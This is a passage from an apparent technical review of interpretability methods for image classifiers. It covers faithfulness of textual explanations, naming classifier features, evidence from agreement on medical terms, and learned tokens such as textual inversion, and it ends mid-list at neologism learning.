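The same researchers dropped the concept image in their next method, FaithTrace. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, note that for a brambling, a kind of finch, both TEXTER and Text-To-Concept gave phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", which would suit many birds. FaithTrace gave "orange mottled plumage". It scores a phrase t by

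influence = ∇g(z) · v

where z is the classifier's activation vector for the photograph, g is the score of the predicted class, and ∇g(z) lists how fast that score rises with each activation. The vector v has length 1 and points in the direction that most quickly makes z more similar to the phrase in CLIP's space.

Suppose the classifier and CLIP use the same two-dimensional space, with "orange plumage" along the first axis and "birdseed" along the second. Let z be (3, 4), and let the class score be twice the first number plus the second, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.

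| | "Orange plumage" | "Birdseed" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the photograph | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Direction v | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Influence | 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.0 | −2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = −1.0 |
| Contribution to the class score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

A method that ranks phrases by similarity returns "birdseed", and FaithTrace returns "orange plumage". The last row shows a weakness in the measure, because birdseed has a negative influence even though the classifier used it for 4 of the 10 points. Similarity depends on proportions, so making the photograph more like birdseed also makes it less like orange plumage, which counts for more. The influence score measures the effect of adding more of a feature to the photograph, not how much the feature has already contributed.

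The researchers tested FaithTrace on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows how often each method's top phrase had a negative influence on the class it was supposed to explain.

| Classifier | Random candidate | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 39.0% | 25.4% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 62.1% | 42.1% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
| Small ViT trained without labels (DINO) | 78.7% | 48.7% | 62.5% | 4.2% |

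FaithTrace was bound to win, because it chooses the phrase with the highest influence, which is what the test measures. It also won when the researchers moved the activations by 1% to 32% of their length instead of an infinitesimal amount, but they moved them in the same directions. The results for the other methods are more informative. TEXTER is designed to find what drives a prediction, but for many of its phrases, adding more of the feature described would have lowered the class score. Given the weakness above, this doesn't prove that the classifier made its prediction without those features.

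Two other results support FaithTrace without relying on its own score. When the researchers moved a photograph's activations far towards "vibrant blue plumage" and synthesised an image to match, the image showed blue, feather-like structures, so the directions seem to correspond roughly to the words. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat" as the explanation, while the other methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". Most of the heron photographs in the training set show wetlands, so FaithTrace's explanation is plausible. Replacing the background in the jay photograph and classifying it again would test the explanation directly.

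*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models, proposes a test that doesn't favour any particular method. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If "wetland habitat" is a faithful explanation for the jay, someone who has read it should be better at guessing which other jays the classifier will label as herons.

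### A classifier as a weighted list of words

The explanations so far concern one unit or one photograph, but Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, describe a whole classifier. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and breast masses. The classifiers were right 76.5% of the time for skin lesions and 64.4% for breast masses. They then approximated each classifier's weights as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for 14 adjectives in seven pairs, such as "smooth" and "coarse" or "symmetric" and "asymmetric". A word with a positive weight is linked to malignancy.

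For skin lesions, the top words were "low contrast" and "coarse" for malignant and "smooth" and "round" for benign. Most of the weights agreed with medical knowledge, but "asymmetric" was weighted towards benign, although asymmetry is normally a warning sign of melanoma.

Twelve people without medical training classified 50 images of skin lesions, half of them malignant, then did it again after reading the top three words for each class. Their average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, and nine of the twelve improved. The estimate of the gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 19.1 percentage points. No group repeated the skin task without the words, so practice could account for some of the gain. But accuracy hardly changed within either session, so practice probably doesn't explain most of it. Eleven people did the same for breast masses and stayed close to chance, at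 48.4% before reading the words and 52.4% after.

The words thus seem to have helped people somewhat, but they describe the classifier very poorly. The cosine similarity between the real weights and the weights rebuilt from the words was 0.10 for skin lesions and 0.11 for breast masses, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these figures gives the share of the weights that the words capture, about 1%. The expected similarity for fourteen random directions is about √(14/512) ≈ 0.17 if CLIP's vectors have 512 numbers, or 0.14 if they have 768, the usual sizes for this type of CLIP model. This comparison is rough because CLIP's vectors aren't spread evenly in all directions. Still, it gives no evidence that these adjectives capture more of the classifier than random phrases would. Similarly, random phrases could replace real descriptions in the bird classifiers of Yan and colleagues.

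The reader test couldn't have revealed this, because it scored people against the true diagnosis. The word "coarse" can help someone recognise a melanoma whether or not the classifier uses coarseness. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have had to ask people to predict the classifier's answers, including its mistakes.

### When none of the phrases fits

Agarwal and colleagues also found a possible shortcut. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink, so the researchers added "marker" to the list, and it received a weight of 0.11 towards malignant, similar to the other top words. Among the 10% of training images that best matched "marker", 45% of lesions were malignant, compared with 32% of the rest. But the method could return "marker" only because the researchers had thought to include it. With the original 14 adjectives, any influence of the ink would have gone unexplained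 or been attributed to another word.

Other methods have the same limit. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labels a unit with whichever word on a list best matches its activations across a set of images. If the best matches are "striped" at 0.21, "dotted" at 0.20 and "woven" at 0.19, the label is "striped", even if the unit responds to something that none of these words describes. TEXTER and FaithTrace choose from 130 phrases. MILAN can write new phrases, but its description "noodle dishes" suggests that it too relies on what it has learned to describe.

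A longer list of candidate words helps, but not enough. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared vision-language models' representations of each image patch with words in about three million captions and took the five nearest words. GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five fitted for 68% of patches, on average across 15 models. The figures were 32% and 24% for two older methods, which use only the model's own vocabulary. GPT-5 was a lenient judge, accepting words for things elsewhere in the image, but it still found no fitting word among the five for about a third of patches.

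Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, describe a trade-off between faithful but unnamed concepts and named concepts that require changes to the classifier. Their method tries to avoid this trade-off. A language model proposes phrases for a class, and CLIP maps where each phrase applies in the images. The method keeps these maps fixed and looks for one activation pattern per phrase, so that the maps and patterns together reproduce the classifier's activations as closely as possible. Adding and removing the resulting concepts affected the classifier's decisions. The part of the activations that the method fails to reproduce could also measure what the phrases leave out.

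Few methods can return no description when none fits. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) adds a threshold to CLIP-Dissect and leaves out units whose best label scores below it. For TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues suggest treating uniformly low similarities or unstable rankings as a sign that the list lacks the right phrase, but the method still returns its top phrases. FaithTrace could return nothing when its best phrase has a negative influence. This would affect only about 1% to 4% of photographs for the classifiers in the table, probably because at least one of the 130 phrases nearly always has a positive influence by chance.

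A threshold also works only if bad labels get low scores. Sammani and Deligiannis looked for the concepts a transformer used to identify a tench, a kind of fish. The top phrase was "10 legs", with a score of 98, followed by "fish", with 42. The researchers think the model confused patches showing the fins with legs. Any threshold high enough to reject "10 legs" would also have rejected "fish".

Labels that are true but too coarse are even harder to catch, and for textures they are probably the more common problem. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) partly addresses this by giving a unit several labels when one doesn't cover it. For one ResNet-50 unit, the labels covered polka dots and metal textures, both mainly black and white. But if a unit responds to one spacing of dots and not another, "polka dots" will still score well, and no threshold will reject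 it. To discover that the label is too coarse, someone would have to suspect that spacing mattered and show the classifier polka dots with different spacings.

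## Defining new terms for people to use

If "polka dots" is too broad a term for a unit that responds to only one spacing of dots, someone could coin a word for dots with that spacing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that researchers should routinely coin such words (neologisms). They write mostly about language models, but their argument applies to image classifiers too.

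### The argument for neologisms

The argument for new terms assumes that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016, the program AlphaGo made a Go move that surprised top players, and Hewitt and colleagues say nobody yet understands the general idea behind it. They expect even seemingly shared concepts to differ in detail. For example, researchers found a neuron in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded them that what the neuron tracks probably isn't quite what people mean by sentiment.

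Only some features of image classifiers need new terms. The faint pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied have no counterpart in human vision. But several of the butterfly features that Beattie and colleagues found matched traits that biologists had already described, so new terms for them would only be synonyms.

The next premise is that understanding a machine is a problem of communication. People need to be able to refer to the machine's concepts and get it to respond to their own. Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and control as closely linked, and count a new word as a success if people can do something useful with it. That link is the weakest step in the argument, because people can control things they don't understand. Someone might learn that adding a certain word to a prompt improves the answers without knowing what concept the word represents in the model. Hewitt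 and colleagues accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

To be useful for communication, a new word should be short, reusable and at the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of scales on one wing would describe a single butterfly, so people would hardly ever use it. "Scaly" describes both *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A word that fits many *erato* wings and few *melpomene* wings would be more useful. Short words also combine easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

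Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, as they can with a label such as "Feature 1,662". They suggest that new words work best for concepts just beyond what people already know, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In their experiments, they teach new words to a language model by training new tokens, so the results provide no evidence about how well people learn them.

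### Objections to new words

One objection to defining new terms is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models grow, since larger models already share more concepts with people than smaller ones did. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will have more concepts that people lack. The second point is convincing for Go and chess, but less so for everyday photographs, where newer models such as CLIP seem to depend less on texture than older ones did. Even a classifier with the same concepts as people would still be hard to explain, because people have few shared words for textures.

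Others might say that existing words are enough, because a longer description can replace a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a description may be possible for any concept, but say that it could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". This reply weakens their claim considerably, since it concedes that the existing vocabulary may be inconvenient rather than inadequate.

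For textures, they may have conceded too much, since even 15 attributes usually weren't enough for CLIP to identify a bird's species. But a new word isn't automatically more precise than a description. A word defined as "having a fine, soft fringe" is exactly as vague as that phrase. It can be more precise only if examples, measurements or practice add something the phrase leaves out.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a complete map of a network's features and connections, which some researchers would prefer, is impractical for large models, and that a complete map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* hasn't been enough to understand the worm. They also reject the idea that the least abstract explanation is best, because nobody would want to explain a network atom by atom. These replies show that a map isn't enough, but it can still help people work out what a new word should mean.

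### A new term for a visual feature

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) introduced a term for 15 neurons in one layer of the InceptionV1 classifier. These neurons respond when one side of an image has a high-frequency pattern, meaning fine detail, and the other side has a low-frequency pattern, such as a blur. The researchers hadn't expected to find this feature. Photographers call the look of an out-of-focus area "bokeh", but that word doesn't cover the change from sharp to blurred.

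The researchers used four kinds of evidence to work out what the neurons respond to:

- **Synthetic images.** They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The results always had fine detail on one side and little on the other, even when the researchers rewarded variety.
- **Photographs.** Many of the images that activated one neuron most showed a detailed object against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed brushed metal beside a shiny screen, or the text of a watermark.
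- **Tuning curves.** They made test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.
- **Weights.** They traced the connections from earlier layers and found that all the detectors combine the same two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine patterns and one that responds to coarse patterns.

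In simplified form, a neuron that looks for fine detail on the left computes

a = max(0, F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

where F and C are the responses of the fine and coarse groups on each side. Suppose feathers give F = 0.9 and C = 0.1, and a blurred background gives F = 0.1 and C = 0.9. With feathers on the left and blur on the right, the activation is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If feathers fill the whole image, it is 0. If the two sides swap places, the sum is −1.6, so the activation is again 0.

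A person who saw only the hummingbird and similar photographs might have called these neurons "blurred background detectors". The metal and the watermark show that that name would be too narrow, and the tuning curves show which differences matter. MILAN describes a unit from the 15 images that activate it most, so it is less likely to correct a plausible first guess.

The term also applies to similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, which the researchers found at about the same depth in each network. The researchers speculate that detecting changes in frequency may be common in natural vision too. But the term doesn't describe everything the neurons respond to, since the fine-pattern group in InceptionV1 also responds slightly to bright green and magenta.

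This is strong evidence of what the neurons respond to, but weaker evidence of how much they matter to the classifier's decisions. In the next layer, 8 of the 20 neurons with the strongest connections to the detectors help find boundaries, mostly between objects. The researchers didn't measure how much a class score depends on the detectors, or test whether other people could use the term. It may be fairly easy to learn, because it consists of existing words and anyone who knows what "frequency" means in an image can work out most of it.

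### Words for patterns in skin

Medicine provides better evidence about how people use new terms, because many doctors have had to apply the same ones. Dermatologists examine moles with a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Kittler, who edited a chapter on terminology for the online reference dermoscopedia, describes two competing vocabularies. One uses many metaphors, while the other builds descriptions from a few basic elements, such as lines, dots, circles and "clods". The *Dictionary of descriptive and metaphoric terminology* on dermoscopedia translates between them.

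| Metaphor | Definition | Basic description |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | A grid of connected pigmented lines around paler holes | Net-like lines |
| Shiny white streaks | Short white lines, parallel or at right angles, visible only in polarised light | Perpendicular white lines |
| Peppering | Fine blue-grey dots | Grey dots |
| Rosettes | Four bright white dots or clods arranged in a square | Four white dots in a square |

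Metaphors are easy to remember but can be ambiguous. Some dermatologists use "leaf-like areas" for lines that spread from a common base, while others have used it for large clods of various shapes. Experts at a conference of the International Dermoscopy Society accepted both metaphorical and descriptive terms, but agreed that metaphors need definitions and that the field should avoid synonyms and discourage new metaphors. "Shiny white streaks", for example, had also been called "chrysalis", "chrysalids" and "crystalline". This experience suggests that people should coin new words sparingly.

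Agreement on these terms varies a lot. In *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016), 130 people, most of them regular users of a dermoscope, looked for a long list of features in images of moles and melanomas. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists did the same with 200 images. *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2024) instead used 248 images that experts had chosen as good examples of 31 features. All three studies measure agreement on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

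| Feature | Carrera and colleagues | Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues | Liopyris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.16 (all shiny white structures) | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Negative network | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Irregular blotch | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.76 |

The last column looks much better, partly because good examples are easier to judge than ordinary cases. But it also uses a different statistic. Suppose two doctors look for a rare feature in 100 images. Both see it in 5 images, neither sees it in 85, and each sees it in 5 where the other doesn't. They agree on 90% of the images. The statistic kappa is

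κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each doctor reports the feature in 10% of images, so kappa puts chance agreement at 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and gives (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Liopyris and colleagues used Gwet's coefficient, which puts chance agreement for the same answers at 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and gives (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. Many of the 31 features were probably rare in the collection, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the choice of statistic. Even with Gwet's coefficient, agreement was good or excellent for only 14 of the 31.

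The differences between the first two columns are harder to attribute to the statistics, since both studies used measures that behave similarly. The five dermatologists worked at two hospitals in the Madrid area and may have learned to use the terms in the same way. Carrera and colleagues, who recruited people online and offered them optional tutorials, suggest that some participants used their own definitions, or first decided whether a mole was dangerous and then reported features that fitted that judgment.

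Of the terms that Carrera and colleagues tested, "comma vessels" (blood vessels shaped like commas) had one of the highest agreement scores, at 0.44. "Regression" (signs that part of a lesion has faded or scarred) scored 0.11. "Architectural disorder" (a judgement of how disorganised the whole mole looks) scored 0.43 and was also one of the best signs of melanoma. The odds of melanoma were 6.6 times as high for moles with marked disorder as for those with none. A broad term can therefore be more useful than a precise one if people apply it more consistently.

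### Words for patterns in lungs

Chest radiologists also use metaphors for textures, and often agree on them more. *Fleischner Society* (Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues, 2024) is a glossary that links definitions to X-ray and CT images. Earlier versions appeared in 1984, 1996 and 2008, and the new one has many more images than the last. Bankier and colleagues revised it partly because people had begun to use some terms inconsistently, so a standard definition doesn't fix a word's meaning permanently.

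*Mosaic attenuation in non-fibrotic areas as a predictor of non-usual interstitial pneumonia* reports how well radiologists agreed on several of these terms.

| Term | Rough meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Reticulation | A net of fine lines | 0.85 |
| Honeycombing | Clusters of small air-filled cysts with clear walls | 0.83 |
| Ground-glass opacity | A haze through which blood vessels remain visible | 0.73 |
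| Mosaic attenuation | A patchwork of lighter and darker areas | 0.54 |

In *Interobserver agreement regarding the Fleischner Society diagnostic criteria for usual interstitial pneumonia*, five radiologists examined scans of 44 patients. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 to 0.96 for honeycombing, but only 0.59 to 0.61 for the wider pattern of lung scarring that honeycombing helps to identify. *Interobserver variability in high-resolution CT of the lungs* (Widell and Lidén, 2020) also found high agreement on honeycombing. Agreement was highest on "tree-in-bud" nodules, which resemble a budding branch, and lowest on fine lines within the smallest sections of the lung.

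Unusual cases of honeycombing in the lung are harder to judge. *Diagnosis of Honeycomb Lung Is Sometimes Discordant even among Experienced Radiologists* (Watadani, Sakai and colleagues) reports that individual radiologists' kappa values, which measure agreement, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The radiologists often disagreed when the cysts covered only a small area or formed a single layer. "Honeycombing" therefore seems to have a clear central meaning but a vague boundary. A classifier can have a precise boundary, so even a familiar term may not explain why the classifier put two similar images in different classes.

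A fuller definition may reduce disagreement. *Inter-observer agreement in identifying traction bronchiectasis* studied a term for airways pulled wide by scar tissue. When 48 observers used the Fleischner Society's definition, their average agreement with a reference standard (kappa) was 0.62. It rose to 0.75 when they viewed the same images again with additional criteria. Some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images twice, since everyone used the original definition first.

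These studies show that trained people can apply new terms for some textures fairly consistently. They don't show how much the reference images contributed, or how long a beginner would need to learn the terms. Doctors also chose these features because people could see them and found them useful, which may not be true of a feature taken from a classifier.

### Finding out which features people can name

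A classifier may use many features, so it would help to know which ones already have names. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, developed a system that looks for features that help to separate classes, then asks people to name them. It repeats these steps:

1. Classify images with the named features collected so far, and find a group of classes that the classifier often confuses.
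2. Find a boundary that splits this group in two with the widest possible gap.
3. Predict whether people could name the difference between the two sides. If not, try another boundary.
4. Show a person 45 images arranged from one side of the boundary to the other, and ask what changes.
5. If the person can name the change, add it to the list of features.

In step 4, the system tries to vary only the feature being explained. Suppose it measures images by greenness and brightness, and the boundary depends only on greenness. It picks images that span the range of greenness but are all close to average in brightness, so that a person doesn't mistake a change in brightness for the feature.

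Parikh and Grauman tested the system on eight types of outdoor scene and eight animal species. Eight classes have 247 subsets of two or more, so the researchers prepared 247 possible features for each kind of image measurement. Twenty online workers named each feature and rated how obvious it was, from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). A feature counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3.

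The names included "congested", "green" and "spotted". About 12 of the 20 people used the same word for the 50 most obvious features, compared with about 6 of 20 for the 50 most subtle. One feature put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side of the boundary, and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. A classifier could use this split, but people couldn't describe it well.

In this study, a feature could count as "nameable" when people disagreed on its name. Even for the most obvious features, about 8 of the 20 people chose a different word. Some of the words, such as "lonely" and "endangered", described how people felt about the animals or what they knew about them. The researchers didn't test whether a second person could use a name to sort the images, a test that Brown, McDonald and Lindsey ran with samples of materials.

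The system could predict better than chance which features people would be able to name, by comparing the direction of each new boundary with the directions of boundaries people had already named. These predictions saved people from looking at many features they couldn't describe, but restricting the classifier to named features lowered its accuracy. An explanation that uses only familiar words may therefore leave out features that help the classifier.

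Parikh and Grauman's system discards unnameable features, but new words could be most useful for these features. The system's rows of images would be a good starting point for defining such words. Some of the features might still be too subtle for people to learn.

### Teaching chess concepts without names

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts without words for them. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Their method is similar to those used for image classifiers, because each concept is a direction in the network's activations.

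To find a concept, the researchers compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences that it considered and rejected. They looked for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the chosen and rejected sequences. A concept that AlphaZero wanted to avoid reverses the inequality.

They then removed concepts that seemed hard to teach or already familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether that version chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was unfamiliar, they checked whether directions common in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions common in human games. This removed 27.1% of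 those left, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

In the human study, four leading grandmasters each saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and chose a move for every puzzle. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated, before solving new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

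| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Treating the puzzles as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the overall gain of roughly 3 to 39 percentage points. The second set of puzzles was also different from the first and may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the four may have learned something general about how AlphaZero plays rather than the particular concepts. The researchers did make this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions chosen for a concept than from random ones.

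One concept involved improving the position of one's own pieces while limiting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, which weakened the opponent's position, and then retreated the bishop. A grandmaster given the same puzzle had moved the bishop straight to its final square. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and two of four afterwards.

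Another concept involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Some grandmasters also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because they recognised the idea but didn't trust it.

Schut and colleagues note that teaching a machine's concepts may require new language, but they avoided this by relying on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. The study is some evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar concept without a name for it, though it doesn't show whether a name would have helped. It also provides little evidence about beginners, who might not have understood the same puzzles.

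### Conditions for a useful new term

Suppose a researcher coins "flimbed" for a kind of fringe on a butterfly's hindwing. To be useful, the word must first mean the same thing to different people. The researcher could test this by giving several people the same definition and example photographs, then asking them to sort new photographs independently. These should include borderline cases, because the medical studies suggest that agreement on clear examples can be misleading.

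The feature also has to come up often enough to justify learning the word. If "flimbed" replaces a 12-word description, it saves 11 words each time, so by the sixth use it has saved more words than a 60-word definition takes. If a feature appears in only one explanation, it would be simpler to give the description or show the photograph.

People must also be able to learn the word. The best test would compare people who study labelled examples of flimbed wings with people who spend the same time studying other butterfly photographs. Both groups would then look for the feature in new photographs. A third group would see the examples without the word or its definition, to test whether the word itself helps.

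A word could pass all these tests and still not explain a classifier. For example, biologists might all recognise a flimbed wing, but the classifier might rely on the colour beside the fringe.

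## New words learned inside a model

A model that reads text splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. To add a word, researchers add a row to the table and search for numbers that make the model respond to the new token as intended, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

### Textual inversion

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) adds a new word to an image generator so that people can ask for new pictures of a particular object, such as their own teapot. The method, textual inversion, needs three to five photographs of the object. It adds a token, S*, whose embedding starts as a copy of the embedding for a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". It then adjusts the embedding over 5,000 steps, which take about two hours, so that the prompt "A photo of S*" produces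 pictures like the photographs.

The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it a little at a time. Textual inversion looks for the embedding that helps it do this best on the photographs:

v* = argmin over v of E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_θ(y))‖² ]

- v is the new token's embedding, and v* is the best value found for it.
- z_t is a compressed version of one photograph with noise added, and t is the step, which determines how much noise there is.
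- ε is the noise itself.
- y is a prompt that contains S*, and c_θ(y) is the text encoder's output for that prompt. The embedding v affects the result only through this term.
- ε_θ is the frozen network's estimate of the noise.
- E is the average over photographs, prompts, steps and random noise.

Suppose the noise is two numbers, 1 and −2. If the network estimates 0.5 and −1, the error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. If changing v moves the estimate to 0.9 and −1.8, the error falls to 0.05. A prompt that fits the photograph helps the network separate the image from the noise, so the best embedding should capture what the photographs have in common.

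Gal and colleagues compared their tokens with ordinary descriptions. Online workers saw four photographs of each object and described it in up to 12 or up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. Pictures generated from these captions showed the most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. People who ranked the pictures by likeness to the photographs also preferred those generated from the tokens. This is good evidence that an embedding can hold visual detail that a typical description leaves out. The generator may cause some of the loss, though, since such models tend to use only some of the words in a long prompt.

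The method could also learn the style of a group of paintings, but it struggled with precise shapes. This is mildly encouraging for textures, which are more like styles than shapes.

### Faults of the new tokens

A learned token may be hard to use in a sentence. Gal and colleagues found that embeddings far from those of real words kept detail but made the generator respond less to the rest of the prompt, while closer embeddings had the opposite effect. Using two or three tokens for one object worsened this trade-off without improving the likeness. The generator could blend two learned concepts in one picture but failed to place them side by side.

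Perera, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models*, looked for the cause in a generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. They found that the learned embedding's norm, or vector length, was more than 50 times the average for ordinary attribute words such as "blue" and "ceramic". An embedding this long can outweigh the words around it. As a simplified example, suppose the encoder just adds up its word vectors, and the vectors for the new token S*, "beach" and "sink" are at right angles to each other. If all three have length 1, "S* beach" and "S* sink" have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the S* vector instead has length 50, the similarity is 0.9996, so the generator receives almost the same input for both prompts.

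The pictures fitted this account. When Perera and colleagues asked for pictures of objects in ten settings, an automatic check matched the picture to the right object 97.5% of the time but to the right setting only 11.8% of the time, barely better than guessing (10%).

The tokens also often failed to separate an object from its parent category, such as one particular teapot from teapots in general. The probability that a photograph of the object matched the token's prompt better than a photograph from the parent category did averaged 0.59 across five objects, where 0.5 is chance. Results varied so much between objects that the probability must have been below 0.5 for at least one of them, meaning that photographs from the parent category usually matched the prompt better.

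Textual inversion's training does not penalize this fault, because it never compares the object with anything else. A token that encodes a teapot's spout, lid and handle helps to reconstruct the photographs, even though every teapot has these parts.

### Training tokens to tell classes apart

Perera and colleagues generated pictures of ordinary teapots and added a classification loss. The loss penalised the token if "image of a S* teapot" matched these pictures, or if "image of a teapot" matched the photographs of the special teapot. This also made the embedding much shorter.

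The other change kept the embedding close to ordinary adjectives. The researchers took 100 attributes that suit the parent category, found the main directions in which their embeddings vary, and removed everything else from the new embedding e:

e′ = P(e − μ) + μ

Here μ is the attributes' average embedding, and P projects onto those main directions. The table compares the result with textual inversion and with prompt tuning, which uses only a classification loss.

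| Probability of ranking a pair of photographs correctly | Textual inversion | Prompt tuning | Perera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object against its parent category | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Object against other categories | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parent category against other categories | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

The last row shows whether the prompt still recognises ordinary teapots. Prompt tuning did badly on this test, probably because its tokens had fitted small details of the training photographs. The new tokens also combined better with other words, but the setting was still wrong in more than half of the pictures.

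If a feature has no name, keeping a new word's embedding close to existing adjectives could remove the information the word was meant to capture. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the adjectives vary only in the first, and their average is (1, 1). Projecting a new embedding of (4, 6) onto the line containing the adjectives gives (4, 1). If the second number recorded the grain of a wing, which none of the adjectives describes, the projection has erased it.

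Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Class Textual-Inversion Secretly Yields a Semantic-Agnostic Classifier*, trained tokens for many classes without using the classes' names. They began with ordinary textual inversion, then trained each token for another 100 steps on the sum of the original loss and a classification loss, −log P(k), where

P(k) = exp(s · cos(g_k, f_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(g_k, f_j))

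Here g_k is CLIP's vector for a prompt containing the token for class k, and f_j is CLIP's vector for a random training image of class j. The factor s, set to 10, controls how sharply the probability responds to differences in similarity. With two classes and similarities of 0.3 to the right image and 0.2 to the wrong one, P(k) is 0.73. If the first similarity rises to 0.4, P(k) becomes 0.88.

To classify a new image, the method picks the token whose prompt best matches the image. The table gives accuracy with 16 training images per class. The method in the second row uses only CLIP's vectors for the training images, without words or tokens.

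| | Describable Textures | Aircraft | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 34.7% | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| CLIP's image vectors | 54.8% | 40.6% | 70.2% |
| Multi-class textual inversion | 65.5% | 49.2% | 82.0% |
| CLIP with the real class names | 55.3% | 36.1% | 77.8% |

On textures, the learned tokens did better than the adjectives. A token may capture details that "banded" or "gauzy" doesn't convey. But the tokens were trained on 16 labelled photographs per class and the adjectives were used without any, so part of the gain probably comes from learning how the dataset's creators distinguished similar textures, such as "banded" and "striped". All 47 textures also already have names, so the result doesn't show whether tokens can capture features that lack them.

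Reconstruction still seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained tokens on the classification loss alone, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 83.7% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, with five images per class.

### Neologism learning

None of these methods tells a person what a token means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model. Three of the four authors had made the general case for new words earlier that year, and this study put it into practice with a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. For each concept, they followed these steps:

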